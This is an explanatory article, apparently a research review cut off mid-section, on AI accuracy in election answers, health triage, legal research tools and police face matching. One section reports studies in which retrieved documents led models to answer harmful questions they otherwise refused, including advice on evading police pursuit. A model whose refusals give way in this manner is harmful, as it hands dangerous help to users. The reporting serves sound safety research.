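The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven products before the US midterm elections of November 2026: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two features of Google Search. Its founder reported the interim results in October. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) covers 151,872 answers about candidates and voting in 63 close races. The researchers took their questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions so that the questions resembled what people type.

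In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote contained a wrong or outdated fact, and 5.9% could have misled a voter into missing a deadline, going to the polls on the wrong day or skipping a required step. Claude gave a wrong or outdated answer to about a third of the voting questions, Copilot to a quarter and ChatGPT to a tenth. If each of the seven products gave the same number of answers, the other four averaged about 7%.

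Error rates exclude questions that got no usable answer. Of the voting questions asked in Spanish, 32% ended in a refusal, an error message or no response, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

NPR reported the companies' replies in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026). Anthropic, which makes Claude, pointed out that part of the test had used its developer interface, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit replied that it had got similar results through the website. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's answers about elections.

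A developer interface, or API, lets software send questions straight to a model, which makes it practical to ask thousands of them. Claude.ai, the website and app that the public uses, adds several layers. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), published six months before the test results, describes three that might matter here:

- a system prompt that tells Claude to be politically neutral
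- a banner that sends people who ask about registration, polling places or dates to TurboVote, a nonpartisan voter information service
- web search, which can find facts that are newer than the model's training data

If a chatbot gave a voter the wrong deadline, an instruction to be neutral wouldn't correct it. A banner would leave the wrong date on the screen but direct the voter to a better source. Only search could put the right date in the answer, provided it finds that date and the model reads it correctly.

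Anthropic had tested whether search starts when it should. On more than 600 questions about the midterms, Claude Opus 4.7 searched 92% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched 95% of the time. Anthropic concluded that users "are consistently routed to up-to-date information". But this measures whether a search happened and not whether the answer was right. Even if every answer without a search had been wrong, that would account for an error rate of only 5 to 8%, far below one in three. (Claude may have searched less often in the nonprofit's test, or used a different version of the model.)

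Another of Anthropic's election tests used 600 prompts, half harmful and half legitimate, to check whether Claude refuses to help with election misinformation and agrees to help with ordinary campaign work. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately every time, and Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8% of the time. A model can pass this test and still give a voter an outdated polling place, because the test doesn't check whether voting information is current.

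### An old argument about interfaces

Journalists and AI companies had the same dispute about an earlier generation of models. In *The Multiple Faces of Claude AI*, Proof News describes asking an early version of Claude whether climate change is a hoax. The model replied through the API that there were reasonable arguments on multiple sides, but on claude.ai it firmly rejected the idea. Anthropic and Meta had also told Proof News that their chatbots' election safeguards did not extend to their APIs.

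So Anthropic's objection in 2026 had a real basis, because an API test can make the public product look worse than it is. It could also make the product look better than it is, for example if a faulty prompt or a bad search result in the product worsens an answer that the model would otherwise have got right, as happened with Grok.

When companies dismissed its API results, Proof News replied that developer tools are the only practical way to test at scale, and that the companies also sell these tools. When a city government or a small business builds a chatbot on the API, its users get whatever protection the city or business has added, which may be none. The API results are therefore stronger evidence about those products than about claude.ai.

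If the results from claude.ai really were comparable, as the nonprofit said in its reply, missing safeguards cannot explain most of Claude's errors, and the website's safeguards did not prevent them. The best way to settle the matter would be to ask both interfaces the same questions on the same day, publish both sets of answers, and record which model version produced each answer and whether it searched. Gardner promised the full methodology with the final report.

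Other testers avoided the problem by using the products directly. States United's *AI and Elections* tested ChatGPT and Google's AI this way before the midterms and found that their answers were incomplete and inconsistent, though accuracy was improving.

Extra sources of information don't guarantee good answers. In *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) describe a *Washington Post* test in which six chatbots produced more than 3,000 guides for addresses in every US county. OpenAI and Anthropic had arranged for partners to supply trusted election information, but ChatGPT still listed a Senate race in Missouri that wasn't taking place, and Claude listed local politicians in Wyoming as candidates for federal office. Many errors came from websites that the chatbots cited, so a reader who checked the link would have found the same mistake. Some of these websites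 also seemed to be AI-generated.

### What ChatGPT Health missed

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for health questions, in January 2026. Within days, researchers were testing it on triage, the task of deciding how urgently somebody needs care. They used the consumer product, so they were testing the same interface that consumers use.

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood results. They varied four details in each of the resulting 60 cases: the patient's race, the patient's gender, whether the patient had trouble getting care, and whether a friend or relative played the symptoms down. This gave 16 combinations per case and 960 answers in total.

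ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. Three doctors had set the correct level, or two acceptable levels for borderline cases. The product did worst at the two ends of the scale. It under-triaged 52% of emergencies, recommending less urgent care than the patient needed. Digital Health reported this result in *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* (2026).

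That 52% is 33 of 64 answers. All 64 came from two scenarios, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 failures. In some answers, the product identified a warning sign in the patient's blood gases but then dismissed it, partly because the patient could still speak in full sentences.

After a reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies, the researchers added four textbook ones: stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency department in all 128 of these cases. Adding them to the first 64 would cut the failure rate to 17%, but that is no better an estimate of how often the product misses real emergencies, because it also depends on which conditions the researchers picked. The evidence supports the narrower but still worrying claim that the product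 could recognise a classic emergency but often failed on one that was still developing.

The same reviewer argued that the 960 answers were weaker evidence than their number suggested, because most of the variations hardly affected the results. In borderline cases, though, a relative's reassurance raised the share of changed recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%. Race and gender had no statistically significant effect, but Ramaswamy and colleagues warn that the data were too sparse to rule out worse treatment of Black patients.

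The researchers also asked for a confidence score with every answer. Confidence averaged 79.3% for correct answers and 76.1% for wrong ones, and scores in both groups varied by about 8 points around their averages. If the scores followed bell curves, a randomly chosen correct answer would score higher than a wrong one only about 61% of the time. A hospital that used these scores to decide which answers a nurse should check would do only a little better than choosing at random. When the researchers compared answers to the same case, confidence did not predict accuracy.

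### The crisis banner

ChatGPT Health can show a "Help is available" banner with a link to a US crisis line when a user mentions suicidal thoughts. The product adds this banner below the model's reply, so someone testing the model through an API might never notice that it was missing.

Ramaswamy and colleagues first noticed a problem in one scenario. The banner appeared in all 16 variants when the patient described only symptoms, but in none of the 16 when the message also included normal laboratory results, which had no bearing on the patient's risk. A reviewer asked for more cases, so the researchers tested seven scenarios, each with and without medical findings, and collected 224 answers.

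The banner appeared in only 4 of these 14 cases. It appeared in one of the six versions of the three scenarios that described a specific method. In another scenario, where the patient had daily suicidal thoughts but no method in mind, it appeared in 23 of 32 answers.

The results suggest that the banner was unreliable, including for some of the patients who most needed it. Seven scenarios are too few to establish that a specific plan makes the banner less likely, although the published paper describes the pattern as inverted. In their response to the reviewer, the researchers also wrote that they had found no systematic relationship with either severity or the presence of medical findings. The count covers only the banner, so it doesn't measure how often the model's text above it urged people to get help.

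OpenAI said it welcomed independent research, according to The Gentle Light's *ChatGPT Health misses many medical emergencies, study finds*.

### Did the test cause the missed emergencies?

The prompt told ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message and to choose a letter from A to D, even if it would normally ask a question first. One reviewer thought that real patients don't write like this and suggested letting the product answer freely. Ramaswamy and colleagues kept the fixed format because it made answers easy to compare, and they listed it as a limitation. They didn't test any other wording, but argued that results would probably be no better with the incomplete messages that real people send.

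Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested how much the answer format affected models' triage advice. They used APIs because ChatGPT Health was not available in Australia, where most of them are based. In their first study, five models each answered the researchers' own asthma case 25 times with a letter, as the prompt required, and 25 times in free text. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of the letter answers and all 25 of the free-text ones. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the counts were 0 and 25. Two Claude models gave the right advice every time in both formats.

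An early version of the paper presented this as evidence that natural conversation "rescues" the models, but the second study contradicted that. In that study, six models answered the 60 original cases, without the 16 variations, in four formats. The patient-style messages kept all the medical facts but put them in everyday language.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Acceptable answers, all 60 cases | Emergencies under-triaged |
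|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with the original rules | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient-style | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient-style | Letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Question format can raise or lower scores, as it did in the scaffold experiments. Here free text made the models look much worse on emergencies, although overall accuracy changed by only a few points. Part of the reason is the scoring method, in which two language models read each answer and assigned it one of the four levels. In the patient-style test, every emergency answer they rated too low was rated "24 to 48 hours".

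Many of those answers were more urgent than that label suggests. For the ketoacidosis case without blood results, the models typically told patients to check glucose and ketones immediately, see somebody that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't get them. A doctor who reviewed two answers from the disputed emergency cases rated both safe. Across all 60 cases, about 60% of free-text answers gave advice that depended on something the patient had to check or report, and 37% asked the patient a question, but the test ended before the patient could reply.

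Fraile Navarro and colleagues conclude that the 52% should not be read as the product's failure rate in real use. That seems right, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT Health is safe. The models wrote a new answer for each format, so the experiment can't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in the scoring. Answers to the asthma case without test results scored poorly in every format, including the original, where only 4 of 12 recommended emergency care. The doctor who checked the answers doubted that this patient needed the emergency department, so some of the apparent failures reflect a disagreement between doctors.

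In the released data, all five of ChatGPT Health's failures on ketoacidosis seem to have come from the 16 answers about the version with blood results. With the original prompt, the six models recommended the emergency department for that patient in all 12 of their answers. The prompt format can't account for the difference because it was the same in both studies. The difference might come from the product, its underlying model, or added details such as a relative's reassurance, which the second study left out. Running all 16 variations on both the product and its underlying model would help separate these explanations.

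### When the public uses the model

Conditional advice is useful only if the patient understands and acts on it. *Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial in *Nature Medicine*, tested how well 1,298 people in the UK did this.

Doctors wrote ten scenarios, each describing a person with symptoms. Participants had to say what might be wrong and what kind of care the person should seek, from self-care at home to an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the three models.

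| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

The people who used a model did no better on either task than the control group, who used their usual methods. An evaluation of the model alone would have made it look like an excellent medical assistant, at least for naming conditions.

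Some of the information never reached the model. In a sample of 30 conversations, the researchers found that more than half of the opening messages left out relevant details. One participant with a gallstones scenario mentioned severe stomach pain and vomiting after a takeaway, but not where the pain was. Command R+ suggested indigestion, and the participant gave that as the answer. The model had an easier task when it worked alone because it received the full scenario, which included the location of the pain.

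More information was lost between the models' replies and the users' final answers. GPT-4o mentioned at least one relevant condition in 65.7% of its conversations, but only about a third of its users' final answers included one. The models often listed several possibilities, and people without medical training had little basis for choosing between them. In human review terms, this is close to a wrong overrule, although many participants probably never realised they had passed over the right answer.

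The models' replies could also differ greatly between people who wrote almost the same thing. Two participants sent similar messages describing symptoms of bleeding around the brain. One got advice to lie down in a dark room, and the other got the correct advice to seek emergency care.

The researchers also replaced the participants with language models that played the patient. These simulated patients did considerably better than the real people, and their results predicted the real results poorly. A company that tests its chatbot only on simulated users could therefore miss most of the problem.

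The participants were acting out a scenario, so they may have taken less care than someone in real pain, or they may have done better because they had a clear written description in front of them. The three models are also several generations old. Newer ones may ask better questions and recover some of the missing details, but measuring that would take another trial with real people. Even with a perfect list of possible conditions, the user would still have to decide which one to take seriously.

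## Legal research assistants: what document retrieval changes

Unlike most patients who get medical advice from a chatbot, lawyers can check an AI system's answer by looking up the cases, and they have a professional duty to check what they file in court. Commercial AI tools for legal research use retrieval, which lets a model answer from real legal documents and cite them. In principle, this should prevent many errors and make the rest easier to catch.

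Invented cases are the best-known error AI makes in legal work. In 2023, a judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a database of more than 2,000 later court decisions worldwide that involve AI-fabricated material. Most of them concern people representing themselves.

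### From a question to a cited answer

Engineers call the whole process retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The first two steps happen before anyone asks a question.

1. Splitting: software cuts each document into passages, often a paragraph long, because a whole judgment is too long to compare with a short question.
2. Indexing: a keyword index records which passages contain each word. Many systems also compute an embedding for each passage, which is a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. The index may also store the court, the date and whether a later case overruled the decision.
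3. Matching: when a question arrives, the software looks for passages that share its words or have a similar embedding.
4. Ranking: it sorts the matches and keeps the best few.
5. Inserting: it adds these passages to the model's input, often with an instruction to answer only from them.
6. Answering: the model writes a reply with citations, or other software adds the citations afterwards.

An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, write the last two steps as a formula, which in slightly simpler notation is:

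*r* = *G*(*i* + *D* + *q*)

Here *G* is the model, *i* the instruction, *D* the retrieved passages, *q* the question and *r* the reply. The plus signs mean the software joins the texts. Retrieval changes only the text that goes into the model. The model still has what it learned in training and may use it even when the instruction forbids it.

### How one question can go wrong

Suppose a lawyer in California asks whether police may search a car for a driver's identification when the driver can't produce any. A case called *Arturo D.* allowed a limited search, but the state's Supreme Court later overturned that rule in *People v. Lopez*.

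*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested LexisNexis's research tool, Lexis+ AI, which presented the old rule as current law and cited *Lopez*, the case that had ended it. A lawyer who looked only at the citation would have seen a real, recent decision of the right court.

Users can see which documents the tool retrieved but not which passages reached the model, so outsiders can't be sure which step failed. The error may have come from splitting the judgment into passages. A judgment that overturns a rule normally describes the rule first. If the description and the rejection ended up in different passages and the search returned only the description, the model would have received a clear account of the old rule under the name of the new case. Alternatively, the model may have received both passages and misread them.

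If matching and ranking go by wording alone, they could fail on the same question by placing a case from another state about a wallet under a car seat above the California case that settles the matter. Similar wording caused errors in the test. When the researchers asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, Lexis+ AI relied on a source about "moral turpitude", an unrelated term. For a question about whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash, Ask Practical Law AI, a Thomson Reuters product, retrieved documents about motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases. A lawyer would have worked out before searching that the question called for documents about negligence.

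A model can also misread the right case. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, also from Thomson Reuters, several times stated the opposite of what a court had decided. In one answer, it presented a position on players' rights in the game *Second Life* as the court's own, when the court was only describing an announcement by the defendant, the game's maker.

Citing real cases is therefore a low standard. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool could avoid fake citations by citing *Brown v. Board of Education*, the school segregation case, in every answer. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which the source must support the claim and have authority in the relevant jurisdiction and court on the relevant date.

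### The Stanford test of 2024

Before the test, LexisNexis had advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, and a Thomson Reuters executive had said that retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero".

Magesh and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, wrote or collected 202 questions and pre-registered them:

- 80 were general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation
- 70 depended on the place or date, for example because a court had overruled a case
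- 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion
- 22 contained a false premise

The researchers pasted each question into the three commercial tools and put it to GPT-4 without retrieval. People with legal training marked the answers by hand. Another marker independently scored a sample of 48 answers, and the two sets of marks agreed 85.4% of the time.

A response counted as hallucinated if it contained any false information or cited a source that did not support its claim. It counted as incomplete if the tool refused to answer, or if the answer was correct but cited nothing for its main points. It counted as accurate only if it was correct and properly supported.

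| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% of the questions, more than any of the three legal tools. But two of the tools also left many more questions without a usable answer than GPT-4 did. Excluding incomplete answers, the hallucination rate is about 21% for Lexis+ AI, 44% for Westlaw and 46% for Ask Practical Law AI. Magesh and colleagues found that when the two Thomson Reuters tools did answer, their answers were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. Much of these two tools' advantage over GPT-4 may therefore have come from answering less often.

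The comparison with GPT-4 doesn't isolate the effect of retrieval either. The researchers told GPT-4 to cite cases and not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which may have discouraged it from admitting it didn't know. The commercial tools had their own hidden instructions. Westlaw's tool appears to run on GPT-4, so the fall from 43% to 33% is the closest thing here to a before-and-after figure, but it reflects everything Thomson Reuters built around the model, not just the search.

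Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations but only 20% of Westlaw's, while reasoning errors contributed to 28% of Lexis+ AI's and 61% of Westlaw's. A hallucination could have several causes, which the researchers inferred by comparing the retrieved documents with the answer. A better search engine would probably have helped Lexis+ AI more than Westlaw, which often found useful documents but produced faulty reasoning about them. Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave them more chances to include a false statement.

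### Objections to the test

Thomson Reuters turned down three requests for access to AI-Assisted Research, its main Westlaw tool. The first version of the study therefore covered only the company's more limited product, Ask Practical Law AI, which searches articles by the company's own lawyers and not court decisions. After those results came out, the company gave the researchers access to AI-Assisted Research, which answered more questions accurately than Ask Practical Law AI but also hallucinated about twice as often.

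After the test, LexisNexis released a new version of its tool and said that "our promise is not perfection", only that its linked citations were free of hallucinations. Magesh and colleagues had already argued that this is true only in the narrow sense that the links lead to real documents. Their definition of hallucination seems closer to what a lawyer needs, because citing a real case does little for a brief if the court held the opposite of what the brief claims.

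A fairer objection is that the questions were harder than ordinary legal work. Magesh and colleagues accept that their figures do not estimate how often the tools go wrong in daily use, and reply that only the vendors know what lawyers ask. They were testing whether retrieval had solved the problem, as the advertising suggested, and hard questions are reasonable for that purpose. Articles often misreport the 17% and 33% as general error rates.

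They are also old. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* notes that both companies have since released new products, LexisNexis's Protégé in January 2025 and Westlaw's CoCounsel in August 2025.

### Newer tests

The closest successor is the October 2025 legal research study in *VLAIR*, by Vals AI, a company that tests AI products. Vals AI gave 200 questions from large US law firms to three legal tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), ChatGPT and a group of lawyers who could use any resource except generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians marked the answers without knowing who or what had written them. Accuracy counted for 50% of the score, source quality for 40% and presentation for 10%.

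The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. The legal tools averaged 80% on accuracy, the same as ChatGPT, but scored 6 points higher for their sources.

The test compared legal databases with ChatGPT searching the web, and it did not include a model without retrieval. Legal databases apparently made answers no more accurate than web search did, but they may still improve on a model that retrieves nothing. They gave better citations, while web search did better on questions that needed the latest information.

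The lawyers scored lower partly because they lost marks for short answers that left out details. They did better on questions that depended on context. One question was about a "sponsor" who sells through an unlicensed "broker" in California. The lawyers realised this was about selling securities and got full marks. The AI products scored between 3% and 80%, because some treated it as a real estate question and others missed the right section of the law. This is another matching failure, since "sponsor" and "broker" are common in both fields.

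Scores averaged 14 points lower on questions that involved several jurisdictions, though there were only 14 such questions and ChatGPT's average did not fall. The test may have made jurisdiction easier to get right than it is in practice, because each question came with an instruction such as "Search California primary law".

Markers gave partial credit, so an accuracy score of 80% does not mean that 20% of the answers were wrong. An answer that cited amended or superseded law could still earn two of the three points for its sources, while Magesh and colleagues might have counted it as a hallucination. The difference between the two studies' figures therefore does not measure how much the technology improved.

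The two largest vendors, Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis, also did not take part in the study, and another vendor, vLex, withdrew before publication, according to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). Vals AI allows vendors to withdraw, so its results cover only companies that were willing to have theirs published.

In 2026, the main news about these products came from the vendors. Thomson Reuters (2026) launched a version of CoCounsel Legal that takes a lawyer from research to a first draft of a brief. *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026), written by a Thomson Reuters employee, describes a test in which experienced attorneys reviewed CoCounsel's work on 50 complex tasks from the company's own benchmark. Independent evidence is scarce. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) found that studies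 of legal AI appear slowly and measure different tasks, so each shows only how particular tools performed at a particular time.

Newer models do not necessarily invent fewer citations. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites research on eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate did not fall consistently. GPT-5.1 invented citations more often than the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024.

### When the passages do not settle the question

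Retrieval can greatly improve answers if the search works. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) tested five small open models on 1,000 harmless questions. The models answered 4% to 10% correctly without documents, and 82% to 92% with documents that contained the answer. When the input mixed a limited amount of useful text with distracting documents, accuracy was only 20% to 33%.

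Ideally, a model would decline to answer when the retrieved documents don't contain the answer. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models do this. The paper calls the retrieved text sufficient if it supports a plausible answer to the question. For example, if the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient because there is also a Paris in Texas. The text becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille.

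The researchers labelled 115 difficult questions by hand. The retrieved text settled 63 of them and left 52 open.

| Model | Wrong answers, text sufficient | Wrong answers, text insufficient | Declined, text insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2% | 36.5% | 53.8% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 15.4% | 61.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3% | 40.4% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 17.5% | 19.2% | 73.1% |
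| Gemma 27B | 25.4% | 34.6% | 55.8% |

Claude was very reliable when it had sufficient text. When the text was insufficient and Claude answered anyway, about four in five of its answers were wrong, compared with two in five for GPT-4o. These shares rest on only 20 to 24 answers per model, and all the models are from 2024. The pattern is still a problem for users, because answers come with documents attached whether or not the text is sufficient.

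Joren and colleagues also found that models declined fewer questions when they had documents. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every question without retrieval and 18.6% with it, while Claude's rate fell from 84.1% to 52%. These figures appear to come from a set of questions about current facts, for which the retrieved text was sufficient 77.4% of the time. If so, Gemini had enough text to justify answering most of the additional questions.

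Blocking every answer based on insufficient text would also block many correct ones. On larger question sets, the leading models still got 35% to 62% of such questions right, sometimes because they had learned the fact in training and sometimes by guessing between two options. To predict which answers were wrong, Joren and colleagues therefore combined the model's own confidence with a label for whether the text was sufficient. Withholding the riskiest answers raised the share of correct answers among the rest by 2% to 10%. A law firm could send the withheld questions to a person.

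Teaching a model to say "I don't know" was harder. The researchers gave a small Mistral model extra training in which some of the answers were "I don't know". On one question set, the share of questions it declined then fell from 11.8% to 2.2%, and its wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%.

Text can be sufficient in this sense and still be wrong, because it only has to support a plausible answer. A passage from *Arturo D.* would count as sufficient for the question about the car search, but a legal tool would also have to check whether the rule is still in force.

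### Harmful questions with documents attached

Retrieval can also make a model answer questions it would otherwise refuse. An and colleagues put 5,592 harmful questions to 11 models, with and without retrieved documents. For each question, a keyword search picked five paragraphs from more than 20 million in English Wikipedia. The prompt included an instruction to use only those paragraphs, and another model judged whether the reply was unsafe.

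| Model | Unsafe replies, no documents | Unsafe replies, harmless documents | Unsafe replies, harmful documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Gemma 7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |

The researchers classed a set of five paragraphs as harmful if at least one contained a harmful answer, which happened for only 5.3% of questions. Llama 3 8B's overall rate of unsafe replies with retrieval was therefore:

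0.947 × 7.9% + 0.053 × 31.5% ≈ 9.2%

About four-fifths of that comes from questions with harmless documents, so cleaning up the document collection would have removed only a small part of the problem.

An and colleagues read a sample of these replies and found that some models put harmless information to harmful use. For example, one used a document about police GPS trackers to give advice on evading pursuit. Others ignored the instruction to use only the documents and added harmful details from their training. The researchers suspect that safety training covers direct questions better than requests to summarise sources.

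A weak model can look safe. Gemma 7B gave unsafe replies at a low rate, but this may be partly because it had trouble finding answers in documents. In a separate test with documents, it refused 22.2% of harmless questions, apparently for the same reason.

In the experiment, the prompt with documents also had different instructions from the prompt without them. Some of the increase could therefore come from the instruction to answer from sources, whatever the sources contained.

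Indira Saravanan and Fraser separated some of these explanations in their 2026 follow-up. They tested each of the five small models on 346 harmful questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia. The models received no documents, documents including the answer, documents on the same topic without the answer, or random harmless documents. A reply counted as unsafe if at least two of three automated judges flagged it.

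All five models gave the most unsafe replies when the answer was in the documents. When the documents covered the same topic but lacked the answer, the rate of unsafe replies stayed near or fell below its original level for three models, rose slightly for Phi-4, and rose clearly for Qwen 2.5. Qwen refused one question about a chemical weapon when it had no documents. With related documents, its response included a statement that they didn't contain the answer, followed by an answer of its own.

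Random documents made every model safer, which counts against the idea that a long input alone weakens a model's safeguards. But the models often refused because the documents lacked the requested information, not because the request was dangerous. A model that refuses for this reason may comply once the search finds that information.

The 2025 finding holds up only in part. Harmless documents can weaken refusals, but in the follow-up they clearly did so for only one model in five. That test left out commercial models because the questions would have broken their terms of service, so it can't show whether the products most people use have improved since GPT-4o. It does confirm that a model's refusal rate without documents is a poor predictor of how often a product with retrieval will refuse.

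The experiment would be interesting to repeat on legal archives, since court decisions often describe in detail how people committed crimes. The right behaviour is less obvious there, because a defence lawyer may have good reason to ask exactly how a fraud worked.

### Do citations make lawyers check more?

A link to the source lets a careful lawyer compare the case with the claim more quickly. But it can also make an answer look as if somebody has already checked it, which can encourage automation bias. Magesh and colleagues consider a real citation that doesn't support its claim potentially more dangerous than an invented case. A lawyer can catch an invented case by searching for it and finding nothing, but has to read and understand a real one to see that it doesn't support the claim.

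The briefs in *United States v. Farris*, which a US federal appeals court decided in April 2026, contained this kind of error. They cited real authorities but attributed quotations to them that the judges could not find anywhere, and they misstated what the court had held in two earlier cases. According to the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary*, the defendant's lawyer admitted having staff draft the briefs with CoCounsel and filing them without properly verifying the citations. The court removed the lawyer from the appeal and refused payment for the work. An extract from the opinion on The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) shows that the judges first became suspicious because of a file name, "CoCounsel Skill Results".

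Anyone who looked for the quotations in the cited sources would have caught the problem. This is only one case, though, and courts rarely hear about errors that lawyers correct before filing.

Some designs make answers harder to check. Magesh and colleagues noticed that Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. They suspect that the software added citations after the model wrote the answer and left out any case that Westlaw had flagged as no longer good law. If so, a filter meant to keep bad cases out of the answer left the rule in and removed the citation that could have alerted the reader.

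Checking everything also takes time, and saving time is the main reason to buy the tool. Software might do some of the checking. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) inserted citation errors into 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs and asked five models to find them. GPT-5, working as an agent, found 84.4% of the errors, but its F1 score was 55.0%. If both figures describe the same set of warnings, only about 41% of the warnings were correct, or about three false alarms for every two real errors. A lawyer who received that many false alarms might start to ignore the warnings. All the models had trouble with the subtler errors.

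None of these studies measured how well a lawyer works with the tool. Vals AI compared lawyers working without AI to AI tools working alone, and Magesh and colleagues graded the tools' answers directly. A better experiment would give lawyers a mix of right and wrong answers, some with citations and some without, and count the errors they catch and the correct answers they reject.

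## UK police face searches: moving the match threshold

Thousands of times a month, UK police officers compare a frame from a shop camera with a custody photo that software has picked because it resembles the person in the frame. Unlike a lawyer, who can look up a doubtful citation, the officer has only the two faces to go on until other evidence turns up.

In September 2024, police chiefs learned that the software made more false matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. They raised the match threshold, but reversed the decision the following month after forces complained. The public found out in December 2025.

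### How a search works

The Police National Database holds about 19 million custody images (photos of people detained at police stations). Police run about 25,000 face searches on it each month, according to the *Summary* (2025) from the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry.

An officer starts with a probe image, a picture of an unknown person, perhaps from CCTV, a phone or a doorbell camera. The software, made by Cognitec, extracts features from the face and gives each stored photo a similarity score. It then returns a list of the best matches. One setting limits the length of the list, and another, the match threshold, excludes any photo that scores too low. The score measures how alike two faces are, not the probability that they belong to the same person.

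A trained operator compares the candidates with the probe image. If the operator confirms a match, an investigating officer checks it again and looks for evidence to support it. Police are supposed to treat the result as intelligence (a lead to follow up), never as evidence.

A human operator reviews every candidate on the list, so the software makes no final decisions. But if the right person scores just below the threshold, the operator will not see them.

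### The laboratory test

In *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, tested the version of the software that police use. Its 401 volunteers, from acting agencies and the police cadets, supplied the probe images, which included selfies and phone pictures. The laboratory searched for them among about 180,000 custody photos, with roughly equal numbers of Asian, Black and white women and men. The database contained a photo of the volunteer in 3,513 searches and didn't in 3,914.

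With no threshold, the right person ranked first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. But a search for somebody who isn't in the database also returns a list of people, all of them wrong. A threshold can leave that list empty.

At a threshold of 0.9, the software found the right person in 91.9% of searches and made no false matches. At 0.8 it found 99.0%, and 2.7% of searches for people who weren't in the database returned at least one false match. At 0.7 the figures were 99.8% and 32.6%.

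| Person in the probe image | False matches at 0.85 | At 0.8 | At 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.4% | 3.8% | 41.7% |
| Men | 0.1% | 1.5% | 23.2% |
| Asian | 0.2% | 4.0% | 43.7% |
| Black | 0.6% | 5.5% | 51.0% |
| White | 0.0% | 0.04% | 11.6% |
| Aged 12–20 | 0.3% | 3.3% | 33.8% |
| Aged 21–29 | 0.7% | 5.2% | 44.5% |
| Aged 30–41 | 0.0% | 2.2% | 36.9% |
| Aged 42–76 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 15.7% |

The most widely reported result was that, at a threshold of 0.8, false matches were almost 100 times as common for Black women (9.9%) as for white women (0.1%). The difference is real, but the factor of 100 is very imprecise because the test included only 60 Black women and the standard errors suggest that the rate for white women is based on a single false match.

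At the lower threshold of 0.7, the rates were 71.6% and 14.9%. Both groups had many more false matches, and the gap between their rates widened from about 10 percentage points to 57. The ratio between the rates fell to less than five, however, so anyone who looked only at the ratio might conclude that the lower threshold was fairer.

### Correct matches gained, false matches added

The table below uses the laboratory's figures to show how much each group's results changed when the threshold was lowered. It gives correct matches per 1,000 searches for people who are in the database, and false matches per 1,000 searches for people who aren't.

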